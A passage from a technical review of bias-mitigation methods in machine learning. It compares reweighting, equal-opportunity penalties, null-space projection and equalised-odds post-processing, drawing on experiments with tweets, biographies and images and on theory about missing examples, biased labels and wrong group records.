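| Correlation: AAE's share of happy tweets and SAE's share of sad tweets, from 20% to 80% | 50% happy | Only ordinary training and null-space projection changed much |
| Class ratio: from 20% to 80% happy | No correlation | Inverse-frequency weights and the global penalty were clearly best; most other methods varied in accuracy |
| Correlation: the same shares, from 10% to 90% | 90% happy | The same two had the best accuracy and distance; only they and downsampling kept a steady gap |
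| Class ratio: from 10% to 90% happy | 90% correlation | The same two had the best accuracy and distance; every method except null-space projection kept a fairly steady gap |

Most methods could thus easily correct for group–label correlation alone, and most of the difficulty came from a skewed class ratio. The third experiment includes the 18/72/8/2 composition discussed earlier, in which the rarest tweets get a weight of 12.5. Inverse-frequency weighting worked even with this composition, perhaps because 2% of 100,000 tweets is still 2,000.

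The test set helps to explain these results. Its four cells are the same size, and inverse-frequency weights give the training data the same mix. Downsampling, as Han and colleagues ran it, keeps the class ratio, so when 90% of the training tweets are happy, the classifier trains on a mix quite unlike the test set's. Kamiran–Calders weights also keep the class ratio and would probably have lost accuracy for the same reason, although Han and colleagues did not try them. Keeping the class ratio would be an advantage if the classifier's real users also wrote happy tweets 90% of the time.

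These experiments are therefore good evidence about inverse-frequency weighting, but not about equalised-odds post-processing. The only post-processing method Han and colleagues tested was null-space projection, which edits representations and does not adjust decisions by group. They also retrained the classifier for every composition, so the earlier result about base-rate changes, which holds only for a fixed classifier, does not show how equalised-odds post-processing would have performed.

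The size of the gap does not show which group gained and which lost, as in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues. On the original tweets, reweighting gave higher accuracy on equal-sized cells, so it cannot have narrowed the gap only by adding errors, but one group may still have lost.

### How the training penalty works

The penalty comes from *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022). Let L(g, y) be the average loss in a cell, L(y) the average loss among all examples with that label, and L the average over the whole training set. The within-label version adds

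λ × Σ |L(g, y) − L(y)|

to the training loss, where the sum runs over all cells and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The global version replaces L(y) with L.

The difference between the within-label and global versions matters when one label is rare. A classifier may do equally badly on the rare label in both groups. The within-label version then adds nothing, because the groups' losses match. The global version compares each cell with the whole training set, so it still pushes the classifier to improve on the rare label.

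The global penalty resembles reweighting because the overall loss is itself an average of the cell losses. At each step, training proceeds as if every example in a cell had the weight

1 − λS + λ × s / p,

where p is the cell's share of the data, s is +1 if the cell's loss is above average and −1 if it is below, and S is the sum of s over all cells.

In the original tweets, suppose the two 10% cells have above-average losses and the two 40% cells have below-average losses. S is then zero, and the weights depend on λ:

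| λ | Weight in the 10% cells | Weight in the 40% cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 6 | −0.25 |

At λ = 0.15 the penalty gives exactly the inverse-frequency weights, but its weights change as the classifier learns. If a small cell's loss falls below the average, s changes sign and training stops favouring that cell, whereas its inverse-frequency weight would stay at 2.5. With a large λ, weights can become negative, and training then raises the loss on cells that the classifier already handles well. Han and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over fixed weights. It may account for the penalty's smaller gap on the original tweets, but it is also a form of levelling down.

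### Why null-space projection was sensitive

Null-space projection starts by training a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation. That classifier's weights, w, define a direction in which the groups differ. The method removes this direction from every representation x by replacing it with

x − (w·x / w·w) × w,

where w·x is the dot product. The groups may still differ in other directions, so the method trains a new group classifier on what is left and repeats the process. Han and colleagues used 300 group classifiers for the tweets.

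A direction that predicts the group may also predict the label. In the original tweets, guessing that every happy tweet is in African American English and every sad one is in Standard American English is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% when there is no correlation. A classifier trained to predict the variety of English can therefore gain accuracy by using signs of happiness, and projection then removes some of the information needed to classify sentiment.

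*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by Kumar and colleagues that both adversarial training and this kind of editing can backfire when label and group are correlated, because a classifier that detects the group does not reliably show which features are due to the group. Han and colleagues add that skewed group sizes can bias the group classifier, and that the method ignores labels even though equal opportunity compares people with the same label.

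### Balanced data is not enough

Ordinary training had a smaller gap when 40% of the happy tweets were in African American English than when the tweets were perfectly balanced at 50%. In the experiment without correlation, every method still had a gap of roughly 10 to 18 points at every class ratio.

DeepMoji may represent one variety of English better than the other, or represent tweets in one variety as happier than they are. Balancing the cells does not correct either problem, but a slight correlation in the opposite direction could offset the error. The 40% result comes from a chart for one data set, so it supports the claim that balance is insufficient more strongly than the claim that 40% is the right target.

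Inverse-frequency weights imitate balanced data, so they cannot be expected to remove a gap that balanced data would leave. With these weights, the gap on the original tweets is 13.8 points, in the middle of the range for uncorrelated data. Methods that respond to the classifier's actual losses can reduce the gap further, and the gaps of 9 to 10 points under the training penalties are consistent with this.

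### Twenty-eight professions

The ranking changed when Han and colleagues used the online biographies described earlier. They took the representations from BERT, a general-purpose language model that they again left unchanged. The 28 professions and two genders make 56 cells, and the test set keeps the natural mix of professions instead of giving each cell an equal share.

Under joint balance, which changes the mix of professions and genders together, the global penalty did better than the other methods. Moving from the original composition to a balanced one made classifiers fairer but not more accurate, because the test set still had many professors and few rappers. Going past balance towards α = 2 made ordinary training much less fair and much less accurate. The drop in accuracy fits the one that Han, Baldwin and Cohn found with inverse-frequency weights.

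When only the correlation between gender and profession varied, adversarial training did best. It does not use the label, so extra professions do not make its task harder. The within-label penalty did better than the global one, which also pushed the model to correct the class ratio. The other methods reached similar accuracy, except for downsampling.

Downsampling performed poorly because it discards most of the data. In the original biographies, only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so balancing men and women leaves 366 dietitians, or 14%. To keep the class ratio, downsampling must then discard 86% of every other profession, including professors, who are already nearly balanced by gender. Weighting would keep all of these examples. FairBatch, which also resamples, stopped with an error at α = 1.75 and 2 because some batches contained nobody from the smallest cell.

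### A test with no classes

Han and colleagues also tested a regression task, in which the model predicts a number. The data were 2,883 Facebook posts that two people had rated for how positive they were, on a scale from 1 to 9. Weighting by cell needs labels, so Han and colleagues sorted the ratings into bins and treated each bin as a label. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and unfairness by the difference in that correlation between male and female authors. Both are multiplied by 100 here:

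| Method | Correlation | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 14.8 | 39.5 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 63.7 | 15.3 | 39.4 |
| Global penalty | 65.4 | 15.0 | 37.7 |
| Within-label penalty | 65.9 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| FairBatch | 68.3 | 14.8 | 35.0 |
| Diverse adversarial training | 69.0 | 14.3 | 34.1 |
| Adversarial training | 69.4 | 14.2 | 33.7 |
| Null-space projection | 70.5 | 11.5 | 31.7 |

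Weighting raised correlation by only 0.3, well within the variation between runs, and the gap grew slightly. Null-space projection, the weakest of the eight methods on the original tweets, was the best here. Han and colleagues suggest that a simple linear method suits such a small data set, while the others overfit it. Most of the improvement was in prediction, since only null-space projection reduced the gap by more than a point.

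Han and colleagues repeated the test with ratings of how emotionally intense the posts were. Weighting again made no useful difference, giving a correlation of 0.62, against 0.63 for ordinary training. Downsampling reduced the correlation to zero, which they attribute to very uneven cells.

### Image experiments and the choice of groups

In their 2022 study, Han and colleagues used models that are now dated, DeepMoji from 2017 and BERT from 2018, and trained only a small classifier on top of each. Later experiments with other models and with images support balancing cells, but only when the developer balances the right ones.

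In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlations in three sets of images and one of online comments. In their chest X-rays, the label was whether a patient had fluid around the lungs. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the label in 87.5% of the training images. The match rate was 95% in one sex and 80% in the other, but sex itself was uncorrelated with the label. In the test images, all combinations of label, pacemaker and sex were equally common. Ordinary training gave 90% accuracy on validation images with the training mix and 66% on the test images.

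They then resampled the training data so that different sets of subgroups were equally common. They also tried group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever subgroups have the highest loss. Averaged over the two methods, the results for the second attribute, such as sex in the X-rays, were:

| Subgroups used for balancing | Accuracy in the worse-served group | Accuracy gap between groups |
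|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The four combinations of sex and label are equally common in the training data, so Kamiran–Calders and inverse-frequency weights would both be 1 for everyone. Balancing sex and label, which a developer who saw unequal accuracy for men and women would naturally try, would therefore have no effect. The gap arises because the classifier relies on pacemakers, so balancing pacemaker and label does more for fairness between the sexes.

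Balancing pacemaker and label overall still leaves them correlated within each sex. The pacemaker matches the label in 73% of the weighted images for one sex and only 36% for the other. These correlations cancel out in the total, which is why adding sex to the subgroups can help. Alloula and colleagues found the same broad pattern across their data sets, and again for handwritten digits when they weakened the correlation from 87.5% to 77.5%. The classifier did better the closer the resampled training mix could come to the test mix, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. This also helps explain why inverse-frequency weights worked on the tweets.

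Other image studies varied the strength of the correlation without testing group weighting. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared eight other methods with ordinary training on coloured digits. When only 0.5% of training images broke the link between colour and digit, ordinary training was 35% accurate and the best method 67%. When 20% broke it, ordinary training reached 93% and beat all eight. In the original tweets, 20% of examples also go against the correlation, but every method improved on ordinary training. A digit's shape is a much clearer clue than the wording of a tweet, so the image classifier probably relied less on colour.

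Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models on coloured digits and census data. They found that bias grew as the group–label correlation strengthened and as one group became more under-represented, even in models designed to be fair. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that benchmarks exaggerate the problem, because correlations in the real data sets they examined were weaker and affected fewer examples. Results at 80% or 90% correlation may therefore overstate how much reweighting would help in ordinary use.

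### Newer tests with text

Tan and colleagues tested balancing on text more recently. They trained all of BERT for each task, whereas Han and colleagues had left it unchanged. The groups were mostly sources of documents, such as two hospitals, and the label was positive in about 20% of the documents from one source and 80% of those from the other. The original tweets had the same composition. Tan and colleagues then reversed the correlation between source and label in the test data and measured accuracy on the source where the classifier did worse.

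Averaged over three data sets, accuracy was 57% with ordinary training, 64% with upsampling and 65% with downsampling. Both resampling methods adjust the cells in line with the Kamiran–Calders ratio, which here has the same effect as inverse-frequency weighting because the classes and sources are balanced overall. None of the 15 other methods averaged more than 62%. Adversarial training, which had done well on the tweets, reached 57%, no better than ordinary training. Resampling also helped on three other data sets, where the groups depended on patients' sex, mentions of race or the genre of a text.

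Balancing did not always solve the problem. When the task was predicting deaths in hospital, it raised accuracy in the source the model handled worse from 37% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Tan and colleagues also trained at only one level of correlation and kept the class ratio even, so they did not test the skewed class ratios under which the methods performed differently in Han and colleagues' experiments. They also did not include the equal-opportunity penalties.

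Researchers now also use the biographies to test generative language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the root-mean-square TPR gap of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, after further training. For each biography, the model chooses between the correct profession and one alternative, which is easier than choosing among 28.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on the full list, without training them on any biographies. Qwen2.5-0.5B named the right profession 47% of the time and SmolLM2-1.7B 29%, compared with 82% for the classifier that Han, Baldwin and Cohn had trained on the task. The paper measured fairness as the difference between the professions predicted for men and for women, which was 28 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 13 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The real professions of men and women in the biographies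 differ by about 23 points on this measure, so a perfect classifier would also score about 23, which is higher than SmolLM2-1.7B's score.

A developer who merely prompts such a model has no training set to reweight, so of the two baselines only post-processing is available.

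## Missing examples, biased labels and wrong group records

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed how many examples each cell held but left every label and group correct. Real records may leave out some members of a group, list qualified people as unqualified, or put people in the wrong group.

### A model of biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate when the training data misrepresent one group. Their true population has two groups, with group B making up a share r. Each group has a best classifier given the features, and these two classifiers accept the same share of their groups. Every person's true label has the same probability η of disagreeing with the prediction of their group's best classifier. Both groups therefore have the same base rate, and the two classifiers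 have the same TPR and FPR.

The training data for group A are accurate. In group B, each positive example stays in the data with probability β₁ and each negative with probability β₀; this loss of examples is called under-representation. Each remaining positive is then mislabelled as negative with probability ν, which is called label bias and might happen if a biased hiring manager had scored the old CVs.

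Either problem can ruin ordinary training. Suppose η is 1/3, so that two thirds of the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept are real positives. Of every nine such people, six are positives and three are negatives. If two thirds of the group's positives are missing from the data, only two of those six remain. Negatives are then the majority, so the classifier with the fewest errors on these data rejects everyone in group B, and collecting more data in the same way would not help.

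Blum and Stangl compared four remedies, assuming unlimited data. Three are forms of constrained training, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data among those that satisfy a fairness criterion on the same data. The fourth raises the weight of group B's positives until the group has the same ratio of positives to negatives as group A. This is how they fared at recovering the best classifier:

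| Remedy | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Missing examples and mislabelled positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalised-odds constraint | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic-parity constraint | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Extra weight on group B's positives | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

The constraints in the table recover the best classifier only if group B is not too large and the labels are not too noisy.

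### Why equal opportunity and equalised odds differ

A constraint succeeds if the best classifier satisfies it on the biased data and no other classifier that satisfies it makes fewer recorded errors. Equal opportunity meets the first requirement because dropping and relabelling strike group B's positives at random. The best classifier accepts the same share of those that remain, so its recorded TPR does not change. As for the second, a classifier that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, where the labels are right and the mistakes add up. Rejecting everyone loses to the best classifier if

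(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0.

A matching condition rules out accepting everyone:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

Both hold if group B is at most a quarter of the population, η is below 1/3, and a few correct examples remain, however many others are missing or mislabelled.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. In one of their examples, group B is a quarter of the population, 5% of its positives are mislabelled and η is 45%. If all of the group's negatives are present, the formula requires at least 30% of its positives to be present. They also allowed η to vary from person to person, up to a limit below 50%, provided the base rates stay equal. For populations of any shape, they proved a similar result for a classifier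 that can leave uncertain cases undecided.

Equalised odds also compares FPRs, which label bias distorts. If group B has 50 real positives and 50 real negatives, and 10 of the positives are mislabelled as negatives, a perfect classifier accepts 10 of the 60 recorded negatives. Its recorded FPR is then 17% in group B and zero in group A, so constrained training has to discard it. Demographic parity fails even when the labels are correct but examples are missing. If half of group B's 50 positives are missing, the perfect classifier accepts a third of the group's remaining members and half of group A's.

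Reweighting fails when two errors cancel out in the recorded base rate. Suppose group B has 200 real positives and 600 real negatives, and the base rate in group A is also 25%. Two thirds of group B's negatives are missing from the data, and half of its positives are mislabelled as negative. The data then show 100 positives and 300 negatives, and 100 of those recorded negatives are really positive. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so Blum and Stangl's weights all equal 1, and so would Kamiran–Calders weights. Of the 200 people whom the perfect classifier accepts, half are recorded as positive and half as negative. With slightly more mislabelling and slightly fewer positives, ordinary training would reject the whole group.

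If base rates differ between groups, the best classifier generally violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by citing offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

### Four equal cells with positives missing

These theorems are about constrained training, and neither baseline works that way. An example shows how far the conclusions carry over. A population has 250 people in each of four cells, and 80% of group B's positives are missing from the training data:

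| Cell | Population | Training data | Kamiran–Calders weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 250 | 250 | 0.75 | 187.5 |
| Negative, A | 250 | 250 | 1.25 | 312.5 |
| Positive, B | 250 | 50 | 2.25 | 112.5 |
| Negative, B | 250 | 250 | 0.75 | 187.5 |

Kamiran–Calders weights make the groups' base rates equal again, but at 37.5% instead of the true 50%, because the formula takes the overall rate from the damaged data. Blum and Stangl's method gives group B's positives a weight of 5, which restores the population exactly. Inverse-frequency weights also restore it, but only because the true group-label cells happened to be equal in size.

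The wrong base rate makes the classifier too strict. If it learns the weighted probabilities accurately, its 50% threshold corresponds to a real probability of 62.5% in both groups. Without weights, the threshold would correspond to 50% in group A and 83% in group B. Kamiran–Calders weights therefore help group B partly by holding group A, whose records were correct, to a stricter threshold.

In the noise model above, the unweighted classifier still matches the best one if η is below 17%. With Kamiran–Calders weights the limit is 37.5%, and the equal-opportunity constraint happens to have the same limit in this example. With the weight of 5 the limit is 50%, the highest value possible in the model.

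As with a change in base rates, random dropping leaves a fixed classifier's TPR and FPR unchanged in expectation, so post-processing can still estimate them. But the classifier is trained on the damaged data. If η is 25%, the people in group B whom the best classifier accepts have a 37.5% recorded probability of being positive, and the others in the group have 6.25%, so at a 50% threshold the unweighted classifier rejects everyone in group B.

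A post-processor that sees only these yes-or-no predictions cannot distinguish between members of group B. Its most accurate way of equalising the odds is to reject everyone in both groups. With the scores, it can set group B's threshold between 6.25% and 37.5% and recover the best classifier. Sharma and Deshpande explain why this works in general. This kind of dropping and relabelling changes the probabilities in group B but not the order in which they rank people, and the most accurate classifier with equal opportunity is a pair of group thresholds. Applying Kamiran–Calders weights before training would also have avoided the collapse, because 25% is below their limit.

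### False labels

Now suppose that nobody is missing, but 40% of group B's 250 positives are mislabelled. A classifier has a real TPR of 80% and a real FPR of 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. In group B the records show 150 positives, of whom it accepts 120, and 350 negatives, of whom it accepts 105:

| | Real TPR | Real FPR | Recorded TPR | Recorded FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
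| Group A | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Group B | 80% | 10% | 80% | 30% |

Equalised-odds post-processing would correct for a gap that exists only in the records. According to the recorded rates, the best combination of TPR and FPR that both groups can reach is group B's, so the method leaves group B's predictions unchanged. It changes 23% of group A's negative predictions to positive and 6% of its positive predictions to negative, which raises group A's FPR to 30% and lowers its accuracy from 85% to 75%. The real FPR gap grows from zero to 20 points, but a developer who evaluated the result on the same records would find that both groups had the same TPR and FPR.

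Post-processing for equal opportunity would change nothing here, because the recorded TPRs already match. They match because the label errors are random and only turn positives into negatives. If 20% of group B's negatives were instead recorded as positives, the group would have 300 recorded positives, of whom the classifier accepts 205, and its recorded TPR would be 68%. If the hiring manager had mainly overlooked good candidates with unusual CVs, and the classifier rejected the same people, the recorded TPR would be higher than the true one because those candidates would be missing from the recorded positives.

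Reweighting works better against one-directional label bias, because mislabelling group B's positives as negatives lowers its recorded base rate and so raises the weight of its remaining positives. When the four combinations of group and true label are equally common and a perfect classifier is achievable, ordinary training starts to reject all of group B once more than half of its positives are mislabelled. With Kamiran–Calders weights, this happens only at about 78%. The common base rate is still too low, because it is calculated from the faulty records.

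*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models on data with increasing amounts of each problem and found that label bias harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation did. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate (TPR) worsened most in all the data sets. Even weak label bias had a sizeable effect.

### The theorem with finite data

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested one of the theorems, that an equalised-odds constraint recovers the best classifier when positives are missing. They simulated a population with three features and a minority of 20%, and set η at 40%. After removing some of the minority's positives, they trained a logistic regression with seven coefficients, with and without the constraint. They then measured how often its predictions on clean test data agreed with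 those of the best classifier, over 50 repetitions:

| Training examples | Agreement with the constraint, averaged over all levels of dropping | Comparison with unconstrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Often no better with little or moderate dropping |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Worse when 20% or less of the minority's positives were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Better at almost every level of dropping |

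With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives missing, agreement within the minority was only 64%. The theorem holds in the limit, but even a very simple model needed a lot of data to approach that limit. The simulation was demanding because, with η at 40%, the best classifier is right only 60% of the time. Cleaner labels would probably have reduced the data needed.

Akpinar and colleagues repeated the test with Fairlearn's version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, which sets thresholds on scores, and got very similar results. But with 300 examples, the method could not run in 5 of the 50 repetitions with 90% dropping and 8 of those with 95%, because one group had no predictions of one of the two classes.

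Relaxing the assumptions did more damage than shrinking the sample. In one test with 30,000 examples, 40% of the minority's positives were missing and the best classifier accepted 80% of the majority but 50% of the minority. Constrained training agreed with that classifier on only 42% of the minority, where random guessing would give 50%. At those acceptance rates, the best classifier's TPR is 86% in the majority and 60% in the minority, so any method that requires equal TPRs rules it out. Post-processing did even worse in the minority when base rates differed, probably because it enforces equality exactly, while constrained training could allow a small gap to improve accuracy.

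Agreement also fell as the minority's label noise moved away from the majority's 40%. This happened whether the noise affected all of the minority or only its positives. When base rates were equal, it happened with both methods.

Akpinar and colleagues also give the example of a hospital that uses past spending to represent medical need. If a minority has had less access to care, the selected minority patients can be sicker than the selected majority patients, even though the classifier satisfies equalised odds on these misleading labels.

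### Both baselines on five data sets

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested both baselines on the Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit datasets and a synthetic one, after deliberately biasing the training data. They created 100 versions of each training set by independently varying the shares of the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives they kept, each from 10% to 100%. In ten further settings, they mislabelled between 0% and 90% of the group's positives. They left the test sets unchanged and repeated every experiment five times.

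Reweighting used Kamiran–Calders weights, and post-processing used the AIF360 version of Hardt and colleagues' method. The underlying classifier was a logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. The main unfairness measure averaged the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, so gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out.

Reweighting's error and unfairness both changed little as more examples went missing or became mislabelled. Post-processing's unfairness was stable across the combinations of missing examples on every data set except German Credit. German Credit has only 1,000 people, so dropping many of them leaves few in the smallest cells and makes the rates that post-processing relies on unreliable.

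Reweighting gave stable results, but two other methods were about as stable and had lower unfairness on average. These were the adaptive reweighting method described earlier, which adjusts the weights according to the classifier's predictions, and exponentiated gradient, a form of constrained training that fits a series of classifiers with different weights and chooses among them at random. Plain logistic regression was also reasonably stable, and often fairer than many of the methods meant to improve it, which makes the stability of reweighting somewhat less impressive. Post-processing could also be stable without performing well, because a classifier that had collapsed to guessing would have a steady gap near zero. The AIF360 version works from yes-or-no predictions, which makes this a concern.

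Sharma and colleagues found that grid search, a deterministic relative of exponentiated gradient, was very unstable on damaged data. Akpinar and colleagues used grid search for constrained training in their simulations, so some of that training's shortfall may be due to the optimiser rather than the constraint. Post-processing gave similar results, which suggests that the optimiser was not the main cause.

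### A guarantee too loose to explain the result

Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for Kamiran–Calders weights when one cell of the disadvantaged group keeps only a share β of its examples. Let α be the size of the smallest cell divided by the size of the largest in the undamaged population, and N the number of training examples. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

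loss of the reweighted classifier ≤ (16/α³) × loss of the best classifier + (16/(α³β)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The first term does not depend on β, so with enough data the guarantee is the same however many examples are missing. But that term multiplies the best classifier's loss by a large factor. At α = 0.2 the factor is 16/0.008 = 2,000, so if the best classifier's loss is 5%, the guaranteed upper limit is 100, although the loss cannot exceed 1. In the Adult data, where high-earning women are under 4% of the total, the factor is more than 30,000. Even with four equal cells it is 16, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the best classifier's loss is below 6.25%.

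The second term is no more helpful, because reducing it to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 74 billion examples at α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The theorem also bounds only the average loss, so it does not explain why the gaps between groups were stable. It does not cover mislabelling either.

In the example with four equal cells, group B's positives make up 6% of the training data when 80% of them are missing, and their share approaches zero as more are lost. Kamiran–Calders weights raise the share to 14% and keep it above 11% as long as one example remains. Directly comparing each cell's weighted share with its true share of 25% gives a factor of 2.8, instead of the theorem's 16, and the factor never exceeds 4. The weights keep the rare cell from vanishing from the loss, but they cannot supply the variety of the missing examples.

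Reweighting does not correct for the scarcity of a whole group. If 90% of group B's positives and 90% of its negatives are missing, the groups' base rates still match, so every weight is 1, even though group B has shrunk from half of the data to 9%.

### Post-processing with wrong group records

Both methods also rely on knowing who belongs to which group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* analyses the case where some group records are wrong when the developer fits the post-processing rule, but each new person's true group is known. For example, an employer might fit the rule on data in which crowdworkers guessed people's gender, then apply it to applicants who state theirs.

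Post-processing does not widen the TPR gap or the FPR gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true label and true group, errors in the group records are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. Second, for each label, the two groups' rates of group-record errors add up to no more than 100%, and neither rate is 100%.

Random errors in the group records mix the groups together, which makes the classifier look fairer than it is, so post-processing corrects too little. In the earlier example, group A had an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%, and group B had 20% and 70%. Suppose the four cells are equal in size and 20% of the group records are wrong. The recorded rates are then 12% and 78% for group A and 18% and 72% for group B, so each gap appears to be 6 points instead of 10. The fitted rule keeps 90% of group A's positive predictions and turns 8% of its negative ones positive.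 When the employer applies it to people whose group is correctly known, both real gaps fall to 3.6 points.

The partial correction also reduces accuracy less because it changes fewer decisions. Group A's accuracy ends up at 79%, compared with 75% with correct records. The paper proves that wrong records never make the corrected classifier less accurate than correct ones would when the four cells are equal, the classifier is informative, and record errors are equally common everywhere, at a rate of up to 50%. This was usually true in its other simulations too, and the exceptions were negligible when the classifier was informative.

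The guarantee requires both conditions, and even a very slight breach of the second can make the gaps larger than before. In a test on the Adult data, the researchers broke the first condition by corrupting group records only where the classifier's prediction was wrong. The gaps grew sharply at moderate error rates.

The paper also tried a realistic source of errors. From a survey of 1,885 people, the researchers predicted gender from two personality scores, and the predictions were wrong 40% of the time. They then post-processed classifiers that predicted who had used various drugs in the past decade. These are averages over 200 random splits for three of the drugs:

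| Drug | TPR gap, before and after | FPR gap, before and after | Error before | Error after | Error after, using true gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5, 7.6 | 10.6, 6.5 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4, 6.4 | 13.2, 10.0 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2, 9.1 | 5.2, 7.3 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

The FPR gap for cannabis grew. The paper attributes this to the small sample, since the gap also grew when the researchers used people's true gender. The other gaps narrowed, most of them modestly, as expected when the records are little better than guesses.

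The guarantee does not hold if the lender must also guess each new applicant's group. If those guesses are also wrong 20% of the time, independently of everything else, the gaps in the worked example fall only to 5.8 points. The lender then applies group A's rule to some members of group B, which lowers their TPR and raises their FPR.

### Reweighting with wrong group records

Wrong group records also weaken reweighting. In the opening table of 100 people, the base rates are 80% in group A and 20% in group B. If 20% of the group records are wrong, the recorded rates are 68% and 32%. Kamiran–Calders weights bring both recorded rates to 50%, but the weighted rates in the real groups are still 72% and 28%, so the real gap falls only from 60 points to 44.

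Experiments gave more favourable results. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers on four data sets, flipping each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%. It repeated each test ten times and measured fairness using people's true sex. Reweighting was one of four methods that performed consistently well, and it held up better than some methods designed for unreliable group records.

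Part of this robustness comes from the set-up. Kamiran–Calders weights do not depend on what the groups are called, so flipping the group in 90% of records affects them in the same way as flipping it in 10%. At 50%, the hardest case, the recorded groups are random, so all the weights are close to 1 and reweighting hardly differs from ordinary training. Any fairness at that level cannot come from the weights. On two of the four data sets, classifiers trained without a fairness method were already close to equalised odds. Ghosh and colleagues also measured fairness by the signed average odds difference, in which gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

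The study also does not show that reweighting beats equalised-odds post-processing, because it did not test the method of Hardt and colleagues. It tested two other post-processing methods, which were the least fair of the seven conventional fairness methods even before any records were wrong. Calibrated equalised odds changes predictions while trying to keep the scores usable as probabilities, and reject option classification swaps outcomes between groups for people near the decision boundary. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the classifiers the flipped records at prediction time, which the guarantee for post-processing does not cover.

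## Small cells and flexible models

The formulas for both baselines assume that the developer knows each cell's size and error rates, which fails when a cell holds only a few people. They also assume that the model can reduce one group's errors only by increasing another's, which fails when the model can fit every training example.

### Effective sample size

Giving some examples much more weight than others makes a weighted average less reliable, as if it came from a smaller data set. The effective sample size measures this loss:

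n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. If results vary equally within every cell, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average of n_eff results.

Take 1,000 people with the 18/72/8/2 composition from earlier. Under both weighting schemes the weights add up to 1,000, so only the sum of squares differs:

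| Cell | People | People × weight², Kamiran–Calders | People × weight², inverse-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 180 | 304 | 347 |
| Positive, B | 720 | 616 | 87 |
| Negative, A | 80 | 8 | 781 |
| Negative, B | 20 | 274 | 3,125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,202 | 4,340 |
| Effective sample size | | 832 (83%) | 230 (23%) |

The smallest cell, with 20 people, accounts for 72% of the sum of the inverse cell frequencies. With four cells, the effective sample size under inverse-frequency weights cannot exceed 16 times the size of the smallest cell, but down-sampling every cell to 20 would leave only 80 people. The percentage also matters less in a large data set, because 23% of the 100,000 tweets in Han and colleagues' experiments is about 23,000.

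A high effective sample size can be misleading because it describes the weighted data as a whole. With Kamiran–Calders weights, the effective sample size here is 83% of the actual sample size, but the classifier still has only 20 negative examples from group B.

### Error rates from a few people

Chance errors in the estimated TPRs and FPRs directly affect post-processing. The typical size of such an error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/m) for a rate p estimated from m people. A TPR of 0.70 estimated from 20 positives has a standard error of about 0.10. Reducing that error to 0.02 would take 525 positives.

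Suppose a classifier has a real TPR of 70% and a real FPR of 20% in both groups, so it needs no correction. The developer knows every rate accurately except group B's TPR, which is estimated from 20 positives. This estimate has a 47% chance of being wrong by 10 points or more, and an error of 10 points in either direction makes post-processing create a gap between the groups. If the classifier accepts 12 of the 20, group B's TPR appears to be 60%. Post-processing then keeps 84% of group A's positive predictions and turns 4% of its negative ones positive, which lowers group A's real TPR to 60% while group B's stays at 70%. If the classifier accepts 16 of the 20, post-processing changes group B's decisions instead, and group B's real TPR falls to about 62% while group A's stays at 70%.

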